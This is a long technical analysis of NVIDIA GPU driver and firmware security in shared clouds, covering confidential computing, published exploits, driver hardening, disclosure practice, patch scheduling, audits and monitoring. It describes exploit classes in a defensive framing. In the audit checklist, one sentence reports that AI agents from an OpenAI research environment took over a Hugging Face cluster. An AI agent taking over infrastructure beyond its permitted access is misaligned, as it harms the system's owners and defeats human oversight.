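With confidential computing, a tenant doesn't have to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system or the cloud's administrators with private data. They can still switch the machine off, because confidential computing doesn't protect availability.

The tenant's own copy of nvidia.ko stays in the trusted base because it handles the keys. When the GPU starts, the driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret and use it to derive the keys for all later traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100. The virtual machine also holds the unencrypted data before it goes to the GPU. If a low-privilege program in the virtual machine exploited the hypothetical flaw, it could read the data and take the keys. The GPU could still pass attestation, because its report identifies the driver's version but wouldn't reveal that someone had exploited the running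 driver.

The tenant must also trust the GPU's firmware, because it sets up the protected memory, holds the GPU's encryption keys and decrypts what the tenant sends. A tenant who chooses confidential computing because they distrust the cloud provider must therefore still trust NVIDIA's closed-source code and the makers of the server's processor.

Confidential computing can still limit the damage from a driver flaw elsewhere on the machine. If another tenant takes over the host through the vGPU manager or the hypervisor, the confidential virtual machine's memory remains encrypted and the host can't access its GPU. The technology can't prevent the takeover, but it could keep the intruder from stealing every customer's data.

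### What it costs the tenant

*Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the main slowdowns come from encrypting transfers between processor and GPU and from extra delay each time a program starts work on the GPU. A model that stays in GPU memory and exchanges short messages with its users should therefore lose less speed than a job that constantly moves data. Inline encryption would remove the bounce buffer and the copying, but the processor, GPU, drivers and firmware must all support it.

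The restrictions on confidential virtual machines may matter more than their speed. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, a confidential virtual machine could use either one GPU or, on certain Hopper servers, all eight. The notes listed Multi-Process Service as unsupported and excluded GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network adapters move data directly to and from GPU memory and is important for training across many servers. NVIDIA's white paper from the same month describes Blackwell virtual machines with up to eight GPUs, a mode the release notes did not yet list.

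Similarly, NVIDIA advertises on its product page that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can use MIG with confidential computing to securely isolate up to seven partitions, but its August 2025 release notes list only whole GPUs. A customer who wants both features should ask the provider which driver release supports them together.

### Weaknesses in confidential computing

Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data moves between a confidential virtual machine and an H100. They found that the contents of messages to the GSP were encrypted, but most of the surrounding information, such as each message's length and place in the queue, was not. A malicious host could use the unencrypted information to follow what the driver was doing. It could also change the queue's pointers, which might cause commands to be repeated, skipped or reordered.

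One of the unencrypted fields is the entry count that GPUBreach falsified to overflow a buffer in the driver. In confidential mode, the driver copies a message into private memory before verifying its contents. A missing length check might therefore let a malicious host attack the tenant's driver, although the study did not test this. The researchers could not determine how well NVIDIA protects data on the route that CUDA programs use, because the software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, but their paper doesn't include a reply.

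Physical attacks have broken the processor's side of the system. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. They placed an interposer, a device that records traffic, between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. The memory encryption turned identical data into identical encrypted text, which let them extract the keys that sign attestation reports. The researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation", which depends on the confidential virtual machine.

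Intel (2025) replied that its technology was still not meant to stop such physical attacks, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Another attack using a DDR5 interposer appeared in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes how someone who also controls the server can replace current encrypted data with an older copy.

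In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur promise more than NVIDIA's partners do. They list protection against interposers on DDR memory among NVIDIA's goals, and replay attacks among the threats that confidential computing addresses. The GPU can't provide this protection alone, because Intel's or AMD's processor protects that memory. A tenant who rents a GPU over the internet can't carry out either attack, but both matter to customers who want protection from the cloud's own staff or from anyone who can make staff open a server.

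### When are containers good enough?

Containers have strong advantages for small jobs. Seven customers can share one A100 through MIG, whereas passthrough would require seven cards. A container starts faster than a virtual machine because it doesn't have to boot a kernel. The provider can also test one driver and update it for everyone on the host. With passthrough, each customer has to update the driver in their own virtual machine, which some won't do.

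NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes a typical use of GPU sharing. The company ran a voice assistant made up of a language model, a speech recogniser and a speech generator, first on three A100s, one for each model, and then on two, with the speech models sharing one. All three models belong to one application, so the shared driver doesn't expose one customer to another.

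Sharing a kernel saves less as jobs get larger. Eight customers who each need a whole GPU will fill an eight-GPU server whether they use containers or virtual machines. Separate virtual machines add eight kernels and some start-up time, which is often short compared with the time it takes to load a large model. Putting these customers on a shared kernel therefore saves little, and it exposes all of them to any flaw in the same ioctl.

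Unrelated customers who each need a fraction of a GPU are harder to serve. vGPU can isolate them by giving each a separate kernel, as long as the operator keeps the vGPU manager patched. On systems without vGPU, such as the GH200, a provider can reserve each host for one customer and accept some idle capacity. If the idle capacity is too expensive, gVisor reduces the number of driver commands each customer can use, but a flaw in a command that CUDA needs would still put every customer on the host at risk.

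## What can vendors change in drivers and firmware?

A missing comparison in NVIDIA's driver let GPUBreach reach the host, and Quarkslab's attack began with an unchecked pointer. NVIDIA can fix such mistakes individually as people report them, but each change in this table would address many of them at once.

| Change | What it prevents | What it leaves | Main cost | Use by NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
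| Checking everything the GPU writes | A compromised GPU taking over the host through the driver | Malformed ioctls from tenants; theft of data from GPU memory | New error handling in dozens of places | No public sign of a general change |
| Fewer commands for compute-only tenants | Attacks through commands that CUDA doesn't need | Flaws in the commands it does need | Keeping the list correct for each release | gVisor does this from outside the driver |
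| Moving code out of the kernel | Direct kernel takeover through the code that moved | Flaws in the code that stays | A new driver design | Partial: much of the work now happens on the GSP |
| SPARK or Rust | Most memory errors | Wrong permission rules, unless someone specifies and proves them | Training and rewriting | SPARK in some firmware; Rust only in Nova, which can't run CUDA |
| Fuzzing | Attacks through flaws that the tests find first | Code that the tests don't reach | Hardware and engineers' time | Unknown, since NVIDIA keeps its internal results private |

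### Treating the GPU as untrusted

Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat all data from the GPU as untrusted. It should copy the data to a staging buffer, check it there and only then use it. The order matters because the GPU can change shared memory at any moment. Suppose a driver accepts messages of up to 16 entries:

| Step | Check, then copy | Copy, then check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The GPU writes a length of 4 in shared memory | The GPU writes a length of 4 in shared memory |
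| 2 | The driver reads the length and accepts it | The driver copies the length to private memory |
| 3 | The GPU changes the length to 40 | The GPU changes the shared length to 40 |
| 4 | The driver reads the length again and copies 40 entries into space for 16 | The driver checks its private copy, which is still 4, and copies 4 entries |

A compiler can introduce this flaw into code that looks safe. It may turn one read of shared memory in the source code into two, unless the programmer marks the read as one that must happen only once.

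A staging buffer isn't enough by itself. The driver that GPUBreach attacked already had one, and the overflow happened while the driver was filling it, because the driver took the number of entries from the GPU. A safe driver would first copy the fixed-size header and check the length in its private copy, then use that checked length to copy the rest.

The checks should add little running time, because the driver already copies these messages and a comparison takes far less time than moving a page of memory after a fault. The engineering is the larger burden. NVIDIA's debug-only checks on the fault buffer test conditions that its programmers believed must be true. In the customer's version, the driver also has to respond sensibly when a condition fails, such as by discarding the message and resetting the GPU. Programmers have to write and test that response in dozens of places.

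Range checks also can't catch a false value within the permitted range. A compromised GPU could report a nonexistent fault at a valid address, and the driver would act on it.

No public evidence shows that NVIDIA has adopted this approach throughout the driver since GPUBreach. Its reply to the researchers concerned the Rowhammer notice. At the end of August 2026, NVIDIA's acknowledgements for 2025 and 2026 did not credit them with any driver flaw. GPUThor took the same route through the driver that month, so whichever version it attacked still lacked the length check. The September 2026 bulletin may have included a fix, since Security NEXT lists out-of-bounds writes among its flaws, but that description is too general to confirm it. The code that receives these messages is in the published modules, so anyone can see whether a particular release checks the length.

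### Protecting the page tables

NVIDIA could also make it harder for an attacker to gain control of the GPU. Lin and colleagues suggest a fixed area for page tables, and also suggest placing the tables at random locations to make them harder to target.

Vendors could also restrict small memory pages. GPUBreach used pages of 4 and 64 kilobytes to fill the page tables quickly. Restricting them would make the attack need 16 to 256 times as much memory, more than most cards have. But it could also make access to unified memory up to 256 times slower when data moves between the processor and the GPU, so a fixed area looks like the better choice.

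The researchers expect that message authentication codes would stop their attack completely. The GPU would store a short keyed code with its page-table entries and reject any entry that no longer matched its code. The memory management unit would have to check these codes as it translates addresses, so a driver update probably can't add this protection to existing cards.

### Fewer commands for tenants who only compute

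A tenant who runs CUDA programs has little need for commands that configure displays or debug the card. Google has blocked Android apps from using similar commands. In *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025), its Android security team reported that most exploits of Android kernel drivers since 2021 had targeted the GPU. Google worked with Arm to sort the Mali GPU driver's commands, called ioctls, by purpose. Ordinary apps on Pixel phones can still use the ioctls they need to draw and compute, but Android reserves the profiling ioctls for developers' tools and blocks obsolete ones. SELinux, a Linux access-control system, enforces these restrictions by ioctl number.

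This method would work less well on NVIDIA's driver, where one ioctl number can stand for many operations. NVIDIA could instead put the filter inside nvidia.ko, which reads the whole request and can identify the requested operation and object class. An operator would then load the module in a compute-only mode.

Such a filter might have stopped Quarkslab's attack, which used an ordinary mapping command on memory that belongs to no GPU. The filter could have refused to map that class of memory, provided CUDA programs don't need it.

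Every filter risks breaking a legitimate program. NVIDIA can avoid this more easily than gVisor's developers because it writes the CUDA libraries and knows which commands they send. The filter would still allow memory allocation and mapping commands, which are among the most complicated.

### Moving code out of the kernel

The 2014 *Glider* project tested how much of a GPU driver has to be in the kernel. It moved resource management into a library in each program's own process, so the kernel only had to isolate programs from each other. On an AMD Radeon card, this reduced the trusted code by about 35% and the interface open to attack by about 84%, with no loss of speed. Results on an Intel GPU were similar.

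Those GPUs were much simpler than an H100, and few vendors have done the same. Microsoft is moving many kinds of Windows drivers out of the kernel, but said in November 2025 that graphics drivers would stay there for performance reasons.

NVIDIA has instead moved much of its driver to the GSP, where a memory error doesn't directly corrupt the host's kernel. But the GSP firmware serves every tenant on the card, whereas a *Glider* library serves only one program. An attacker who takes over the firmware can also send false messages to the kernel module, so the move protects the host properly only if the module checks them.

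### SPARK and Rust

SPARK is a version of the Ada programming language whose tools can prove that a program is free of certain mistakes, including out-of-bounds access and integer overflow. NVIDIA began a trial of SPARK in 2018. According to a case study by AdaCore, which sells the tools, a small team converted nearly all of two security-sensitive programs from C in about three months. By 2022 NVIDIA had trained more than 50 developers and was using SPARK for boot ROM code, checks on firmware images and parts of a small isolation kernel.

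These are sensible places to start, because the rest of the card's security depends on them and they are small enough to verify formally. There is no public figure for how much of NVIDIA's firmware is written in SPARK. The firmware flaws in the September 2026 bulletin show that the proofs either don't cover all of the firmware or don't cover every kind of mistake.

Rust is the more likely choice for kernel code, since its compiler prevents many memory errors without a separate proof. NVIDIA has converted effectively none of its production kernel modules to Rust, since the published modules are in C. Nova's Rust code for communicating with the GSP is about 0.6% as long as those modules.

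NVIDIA could benefit from memory-safe languages without rewriting all its existing code. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. It achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone, an approach that works because new code tends to contain the most flaws. Google estimated that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code. That estimate rests on a single flaw in about five million lines of Rust, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but the rate was clearly lower in Rust.

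NVIDIA could do the same with the code it writes for each new GPU generation, and convert the functions that interpret ioctls and GSP messages first. A driver would still need some "unsafe" Rust to control hardware and call the remaining C code. In unsafe Rust, the programmer is responsible for some of the safety guarantees that the compiler normally enforces.

SPARK can do more than Rust to prevent faulty permission checks such as CVE-2026-65152. A programmer can state a rule, for example that a function never gives a tenant write access to a read-only page, and use SPARK's tools to prove that the code follows it. This takes much more work than proving the absence of memory errors, and code that passes the proof can still be insecure if the rule is wrong or incomplete.

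### Why GPU drivers are hard to fuzz

Fuzzing is automated testing that gives a program large numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Better fuzzers record which code each input reaches and build new inputs from those that reach code earlier inputs didn't. Google's syzkaller has found thousands of bugs in Linux this way.

A GPU driver rejects most random commands immediately. To reach the code that maps memory, a program must first create a client, an address space and a block of memory, and then supply the right handle for each. Some of this state is on the card, and a fuzzer can't restore it from a snapshot the way it can restore a virtual machine's memory. Each test machine also needs a GPU, and a crash may leave the card hung.

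In *Moneta*, Jung, Jang and colleagues (2025) showed how to fuzz GPU drivers on machines without a GPU. They first ran real programs on a machine with a GPU and saved its memory and the GPU's responses. They then restored the saved state in virtual machines without GPUs and replayed the recorded responses whenever the driver expected one. This let them start fuzzing with valid objects already in place, on many virtual machines at once.

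Moneta found five new bugs in NVIDIA's driver, three in AMD's and two in Arm's Mali driver. NVIDIA credits four of Moneta's developers with reporting CVE-2024-0090, an out-of-bounds write. A university team found the five NVIDIA bugs without the company's internal documents, though five is few compared with the 98 driver flaws of September 2026. A vendor with the firmware source could also alter the replayed responses to look for mistakes like the one behind GPUBreach.

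An older tool, GraphicsFuzz, tested drivers with shaders, the small programs that calculate an image. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a retrospective by one of the tool's creators, reports that GraphicsFuzz found bugs in every GPU and driver combination the team tried. One of these bugs, CVE-2017-6259, froze machines running NVIDIA's Linux driver.

Google bought the company behind GraphicsFuzz in 2018 and turned the bugs it found into tests for Vulkan, a graphics interface that many vendors support. A driver must pass these tests to count as conformant, so a driver that reintroduces a bug the tests cover doesn't qualify. CUDA belongs to NVIDIA alone, and no outside body can impose such tests on it.

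Two newer tools, cuFuzz and CuFuzz, help developers find bugs in CUDA programs rather than in the kernel driver, so neither is evidence that anyone has fuzzed nvidia.ko. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) describes an NVIDIA tool that runs whole CUDA programs and records which instructions they reach on the GPU. *CuFuzz* (Singh, Na and Han, 2026) describes a tool that converts GPU programs to run on a CPU, where better error detectors exist, and reports 122 vulnerabilities in widely used benchmarks.

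### What NVIDIA pays researchers to find

In July 2025 NVIDIA announced a partnership with Intigriti, a company that manages rewards for reporting flaws. According to Barlow's *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (2025), the partnership would include private programmes with rewards and a programme without rewards for all NVIDIA products.

NVIDIA now also has a public bug bounty programme that pays between $150 and $15,000. It covers the Container Toolkit and the CUDA Toolkit, including CUDA Toolkit flaws that make the kernel driver "take malicious action", but it advertises no reward for flaws in the kernel driver itself (nvidia.ko). The private programmes may cover those. Some researchers report flaws through Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys them and passes them on to vendors.

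The terms of NVIDIA's programme without rewards could discourage the researchers a cloud most needs, because participants can't publish their findings without NVIDIA's written permission. Quarkslab was free to set a deadline for publication, which probably sped up the fixes for the flaws it reported. A researcher who accepts NVIDIA's terms gives up this leverage and isn't paid.

NVIDIA also bans "large-scale automated testing" under the programme. Taken literally, the ban could cover a researcher who fuzzes the driver on their own GPU, though NVIDIA may have had its websites and cloud services in mind. NVIDIA would lose nothing by adding an explicit exception for privately owned hardware.

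### How much a bulletin reveals

NVIDIA's policy is to give customers enough detail to protect themselves but not enough to help attackers. It doesn't release further technical detail, even on request, and it keeps the results of internal testing private. An October 2025 entry in an online index of NVIDIA's bulletins is typical. It names the vGPU manager and the type of error ("uninitialized pointer access") and lists possible consequences, but doesn't identify the function or feature involved.

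Linux's maintainers publish much more. Intruder's *CVE-2026-53266* (2026) reproduces their record for a flaw in Linux's network filtering that could change memory belonging to a file. The flaw scored 8.8, the same as CVE-2026-65152 in NVIDIA's driver. The maintainers name the faulty function and explain the mistake and the fix. They also make clear that the flaw is in one optional feature of the filter, so an operator can work out whether any tenant could reach it.

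Detailed disclosure can help attackers, and Intruder marks that flaw as having a known exploit. But a short bulletin hides little about flaws in NVIDIA's kernel modules, because an attacker can compare the published source before and after a fix. For the firmware and the vGPU manager, the attacker has to compare binaries, which is slower, so NVIDIA's argument is stronger there.

When security bulletins are short, customers have to work out for themselves whether they need a patch. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for GPU servers at a financial company asked whether they needed to patch a flaw with a severity score of 8.8 if their network had no outside connection. Dell, which made the servers, had referred the customer to NVIDIA.

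Short descriptions can make it hard to tell flaws apart. NVIDIA's October 2025 bulletin listed three null-pointer flaws in the Linux driver. Quarkslab identifies the one it found as CVE-2025-23300, but NVIDIA credits Quarkslab's researcher with CVE-2025-23330 in its acknowledgements.

Machine-readable advisories help operators find affected machines quickly. NVIDIA began publishing an initial set on GitHub on 1 October 2025, in formats that include CSAF, a standard that lets software match an advisory to installed versions. NVIDIA announced that it would publish bulletins only on GitHub from 1 October 2026, but in the same notice it promised to carry them on its website in parallel. Operators should check both until NVIDIA clarifies this.

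Vendors also have to publish advisories on time. Vulners dates the May 2026 bulletin to 19 May, but the CVE records it lists for the bulletin's flaws date from 26 May. A scanner that relied on those records could have missed the flaws for a week.

### Why NVIDIA bundles its fixes

The driver bulletins of October 2025 and January, May and September 2026 were 111, 111 and 134 days apart. A fix that just misses one release could wait about four months for the next. Microsoft, by comparison, releases Windows security fixes every month.

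NVIDIA says the timing of a fix depends on the flaw's severity, the company's development and testing cycles, and whether the fix requires a major release. It doesn't promise to fix every flaw. These are reasonable concerns for a driver that supports several GPU generations and release branches. Operators also have reason to prefer fewer updates, because each one interrupts every tenant on a shared host.

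But NVIDIA can release security fixes separately. In December 2026 it released a fix for CVE-2026-65152 alone, 68 days after the September batch. It also offers a security-only driver for older gaming cards and plans to update it through 2028, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026). That driver is easier to maintain because NVIDIA no longer adds features for those cards.

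The need for testing justifies some delay, but a cloud shouldn't have to accept unrelated changes to get an urgent fix. NVIDIA could keep its regular schedule for most flaws and release a small update for any flaw that lets a tenant take over a host. Operators would have less new code to test and could install the fix sooner.

### Why the firmware stays closed

NVIDIA has said little in public about why it doesn't publish the firmware's source code. It has an obvious interest in keeping its designs from competitors. It also charges more for some features that cheaper cards could physically support, and closed software helps it keep those features off the cheaper cards. According to Linuxiac, the developers of the unofficial nvdriver promise to remove limits on video encoding, direct transfers between GPUs and virtualisation.

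Protecting design secrets is a real commercial reason for NVIDIA to keep its firmware source closed. Protecting product limits is a weaker one, because the card checks NVIDIA's signature before it runs the firmware. Someone who read the source could find a licence check but couldn't load a version with the check removed. Keeping the source closed also didn't stop nvdriver's developers from targeting these limits.

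Neither reason prevents NVIDIA from showing the source to independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement and publishing their findings. Customers would have to trust the reviewers, but now they have to trust NVIDIA alone.

### Fixing the class of flaw

NVIDIA's fix for the use-after-free that Quarkslab reported seems to have repaired only one instance of this class of bug. Using the safer function everywhere would require some testing and a small memory allocation for each operation, but the driver would no longer depend on every operation finishing without a crash.

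NVIDIA's first fix for CVE-2024-0132 in the Container Toolkit was also too narrow. According to Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*, the default settings remained vulnerable up to version 1.17.3. In version 1.17.4, the attack works only if an administrator turns on an optional feature. Turning off a risky feature by default protects customers who leave it off, even if it contains further mistakes.

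NVIDIA now treats the toolkit's old code for preparing containers as deprecated and pays its highest rewards for flaws in the replacement. The kernel driver is far larger, so replacing it completely would take years. But an engineer can search it for every remaining use of an unsafe function and every value from the GPU that the driver uses without a check, and correct them all in one release.

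## What can auditors and cloud operators check?

An auditor with access to a provider's machines can check most of the settings that determine how far an attack through a driver flaw could spread, and a customer can check a few of them without help. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests between April and July 2026 of 25 companies that rent out GPUs. Most of the problems were old and simple. At several providers, the testers still escaped from a container through a Container Toolkit flaw that NVIDIA had fixed in July 2025. The containers ran inside virtual machines, which limited the damage, and the testers did not try to go further. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt work with SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates GPU clouds. They leave most of the failing providers unnamed, so outsiders can't check many of the results.

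### An audit in seven steps

The first step comes first because its answer determines how serious a failure in the later ones would be.

1. *Find the kernel that runs the driver.* For each service, the provider should show which machines load nvidia.ko or the vGPU manager and which customers can call each copy. A diagram shows only what the provider intended. The auditor should list the loaded modules on a sample of hosts and compare them with records of whose jobs ran there.

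2. *Compare versions with the bulletins.* The auditor needs the versions of the driver, GSP firmware, VBIOS, vGPU manager and Container Toolkit that are actually running, not just installed. Each driver version has its own minimum within its release branch. For the use-after-free CVE-2026-24187, AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists Linux drivers on the 595 branch as affected below 595.71.05. A host with exactly that version passed in May 2026 but fails now, because the fix for December's permission flaw is in 595.112.13. One current component also says little about the others. On Azure, Nanos and colleagues found an acceptable Container Toolkit alongside an NVIDIA driver below the minimum version.

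3. *List what a tenant can reach.* The auditor should start an ordinary container, list its device files and try to open a GPU that belongs to someone else. If the provider filters driver commands, the auditor should send one that the filter ought to reject. The cluster should also refuse "privileged" containers, which can use all of the host's devices. Hugging Face had no such rule on a cluster that AI agents from OpenAI's research environment took over in July 2026.

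4. *Read the IOMMU and ECC settings.* It isn't enough for the IOMMU to be on. Linux has an IOMMU "passthrough mode", unrelated to GPU passthrough, in which the host's own devices can still reach all of its memory. The auditor should record the mode that the running kernel reports for each GPU. ECC needs a reading from every card, because an earlier bare-metal tenant may have turned it off.

5. *Find out what the management tools can do.* The provider should list each tool, the account it runs under and the networks that can reach it. The auditor should then try to connect from a tenant's machine. AMD confirmed that its Device Metrics Exporter, which collects readings such as temperature and memory use from GPUs, by default exposed a service to remote users without a login. One provider in the SemiAnalysis tests gave each customer a separate monitoring dashboard, but the access key behind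 it could read every customer's logs. Those customers included banks and a national intelligence agency.

6. *Check the handover between tenants.* For a sample of machines, the provider should have records of the disk erasure, power cut, firmware reflash and restored settings. The auditor can also leave a harmless marker in GPU memory, return the machine and look for the marker before the next tenant arrives. The same checks apply to NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, which have their own processor and operating system. In the default mode, the host's administrator can install software on the card, and reinstalling the host doesn't remove it. The testers found at least one host that left this route open to a tenant.

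7. *Test the monitoring.* The auditor should run a program that makes an invalid GPU memory access and ask the operator to find the record. That record should be on a different machine from the one that produced it.

### What an auditor can do with source, binaries or NVIDIA's help

An auditor can read the published source of the kernel modules to check whether a release has a particular fix, instead of relying on its version number, and to search for similar mistakes. If the operator compiles that source, the host runs the code the auditor read.

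Outside auditors have only binaries for the GSP firmware and the vGPU manager. They can confirm that the files match the ones NVIDIA distributes, compare two versions to see which parts changed, and send malformed requests to look for crashes. A specialist can also analyze the machine code. These methods can show that a flaw exists, but finding none is little evidence that the software is secure.

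If NVIDIA cooperated, the auditor could read the firmware's source and design documents, question NVIDIA's engineers and test special builds that report errors in more detail. NVIDIA would also have to show that the reviewed source produces the binary it ships, because otherwise customers could not tell whether the review applies to the firmware they run.

### Independent firmware reviews

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, runs a programme for reviews of this kind called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). Microsoft and Google helped create it in 2023. Before that, large cloud operators often hired their own auditors to examine a vendor's firmware, and nobody else saw the results.

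*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains the process from the point of view of NCC Group, a security company that performs these reviews. The vendor supplies design documents, circuit diagrams, source code and access to its experts. The reviewer first works out which attacks the device should withstand, then examines it in up to three scopes, each building on the one before. The last column of the table applies these scopes to a GPU.

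| Scope | What the reviewer looks for | Example on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws that let an attacker take over a component | A GSP command with an unchecked length |
| 2 | Mistakes in how components trust each other | The GSP accepting unverified data from another control processor |
| 3 | Weakness against physical attack | A power disturbance that makes the boot ROM skip a signature check |

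In a SAFE review, the reviewer reports flaws, the vendor fixes those it chooses to fix, and the reviewer tests again. The review has no pass or fail result. The vendor decides whether to publish the short report, but must publish it to claim SAFE endorsement. Each endorsement covers one firmware version on one product, and a new version needs a review of what changed. If a device's firmware version has no published report, the device may never have been reviewed, the vendor may have disliked the result, or the published report may cover an older version.

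It is unclear whether any data-centre GPU has a published SAFE report. AMD came closest in public. In *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, Bryankel (2023) wrote for Microsoft that AMD was among the first companies to "prototype" publishing a short audit of its MI300X GPU, but did not say that AMD had published one. For other kinds of product, AMI published reports on two versions of its server firmware, and NCC Group published one on Caliptra, an open-source design for the security processor that checks a chip's firmware. OCP keeps the reports in a public GitHub repository, where customers can check whether a particular GPU and firmware version has one.

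Even a good firmware review could miss the kind of flaw that GPUBreach used, because that flaw was in the host driver. A useful review of an NVIDIA GPU would have to cover both ends of the message queue.

### What public audits of AI services found

Two companies have published audits of Meta's Private Processing, an AI service that runs on NVIDIA GPUs. It lets WhatsApp users have AI summarise their messages on servers where Meta isn't supposed to be able to read them. The service uses AMD's encrypted virtual machines and NVIDIA's confidential computing.

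Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues found in 12 weeks of work, eight of high severity. One was that nothing guaranteed the servers' signed reports were fresh, so an attacker might have reused an old one. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that security checks on the NVIDIA GPUs were at first completely missing. This probably means the service did not verify the GPUs' signed reports, which would have left much of the protection Meta was paying for unused. NCC Group (2025) included the GPU configuration in a separate audit of the service, based mainly on its source code.

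According to heise online, Meta fixed most of the critical flaws before it launched the feature. Trail of Bits delivered a draft report in March 2025, reviewed fixes in April and May, and issued its final report in August. Meta has revised its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, twice in 2026, so the service may have changed since then.

Both companies audited Meta's service, not NVIDIA's driver or firmware. Their work shows that an operator can buy a GPU with strong security features and fail to use them, and that an auditor can find this mistake without NVIDIA's help.

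### Why patching lags

A driver update stops every GPU job on the host, because the old module can't be replaced while programs are using it. Suppose a provider has 1,000 servers, can spare 5% of them at a time and needs four hours to update and test each one. Updating them all in 20 batches of 50 takes 80 hours if every server is idle when its turn comes.

Servers are rarely idle at the scheduled time, so the last column below adds 24 hours per batch for running jobs to finish, assuming the provider handles one batch at a time.

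| Servers out of service at once | Batches | Updating only | With a 24-hour wait per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 80 hours | 560 hours (about 23 days) |
| 10% | 10 | 40 hours | 280 hours (about 12 days) |
| 25% | 4 | 16 hours | 112 hours (about 5 days) |

The update itself takes 4,000 server-hours in every row. Larger batches finish sooner but leave customers with less capacity in the meantime. The provider could also stop sending new jobs to the next batch while it updates the current one, though more than 5% of its servers would then be partly idle.

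Updates are harder to schedule around long training runs because one run may use hundreds of servers and stop if any of them drops out. If a run uses 400 servers, updating them in batches of 50 could interrupt it eight times. The operator would do better to agree a time with the customer, wait for the next checkpoint (a saved state from which training can resume) and update all 400 at once.

But many providers wait much longer than 80 hours before they start patching. Nanos and colleagues found that only a handful of the companies they tested tracked security bulletins automatically. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or more, so a fix that just missed one cycle could wait 30 days before it reached the first server. A provider that wants to patch faster should therefore review how often it patches before it reviews its batch size.

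NVIDIA runs an embargo programme that tells members about flaws before it publishes them. Nanos and colleagues recommend joining it, so that an update is ready on the day of the bulletin. They also argue that embargoes are becoming less useful, because anyone with the same AI model may find the same flaw. A provider with advance notice can still finish its testing early. It should then update hosts with several tenants first. For passthrough customers, it can usually only offer an updated image.

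### What monitoring can see

The kernel log is the best place to look for a failed or clumsy attack. Quarkslab's exploit caused a kernel error before it gained any privilege, so an operator watching for errors in NVIDIA's modules would have been warned. The driver also logs GPU faults as numbered "Xid" errors. Ordinary bugs in CUDA programs cause many of these, so a single error is weak evidence of an attack, but a tenant who keeps causing unusual ones on different machines deserves attention.

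An operator can also record ioctls. Most CUDA programs set up the GPU in similar ways because NVIDIA's library makes the calls for them. A program that creates types of object that CUDA never uses, or that sends long runs of rejected ioctls, would stand out. The recording tool has to copy the data that each ioctl points to as well as its number. A careful attacker can still imitate the library until just before the attack, and a Rowhammer attack hammers memory from GPU code, which an ioctl log doesn't show.

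Memory errors can reveal that kind of attack. After GPUThor, NVIDIA advised operators to monitor corrected and uncorrected ECC errors, unexpected GPU resets and the replacement of damaged memory rows, according to OSG. The researchers advise treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress, The Next Web reports. A failing card can cause the same rise. To tell the two apart, the operator can stop the tenant's job and run its own memory test, during which a faulty card will probably keep producing errors. With ECC off, the operator loses this warning as well as the protection, because there are no corrected errors to count.

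None of these records can be trusted once an attacker controls the host's kernel. The attacker could delete log entries. Security software on the host gets its information about files, processes and devices from the kernel, so the attacker could also make a monitoring tool report a healthy GPU. The operator should therefore send each entry immediately to a separate machine that the host can't alter. Entries that arrived before the takeover are still good evidence, but an attack through a faulty permission check may not have produced any entries.

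After that, the operator needs evidence from outside the host, such as records from network switches. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a switch can record a transfer of that size even if it is missing from the host's logs. However, a patient attacker could spread the transfer over weeks. With passthrough, the tenant controls the guest's kernel from the start, so the operator has to rely on outside evidence throughout the rental.

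### What standards ask of drivers and firmware

Guidance on protecting model weights tends to cover GPUs only in general terms. In 2024 the research organisation RAND recommended that AI developers use confidential computing to protect weights while a model is running. When confidential computing is used on a GPU, the trusted computing base still includes the firmware and the tenant's own driver.

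OCP's S.O.L.I.D. requirements, which Hummel (2026) set out in *Requirements*, are more specific. They apply to data-centre devices in general and don't mention model weights, but several address weaknesses that could expose the weights.

| Requirement | What it would prevent on a GPU server | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The IOMMU is on and not in passthrough mode | A compromised GPU writing anywhere in host memory | False messages in buffers that the GPU may use |
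| Operators can set shared GPUs and counters not to leak data between users | Leaks such as PAGE404 | Operators who don't use the setting |
| A device reset erases all data except persistent settings | Weights left in GPU memory | A changed ECC setting |
| The device refuses older firmware | A return to a signed version with a known flaw | Flaws in the current version |
| Nobody can rewrite firmware after start-up | A tenant leaving altered firmware on the card | Attacks on the firmware's data while it runs |
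| An approved laboratory reviews the design and source, and the vendor publishes a short report | Flaws that the reviewer finds and the vendor fixes | Flaws that the vendor and its customers decide to accept |

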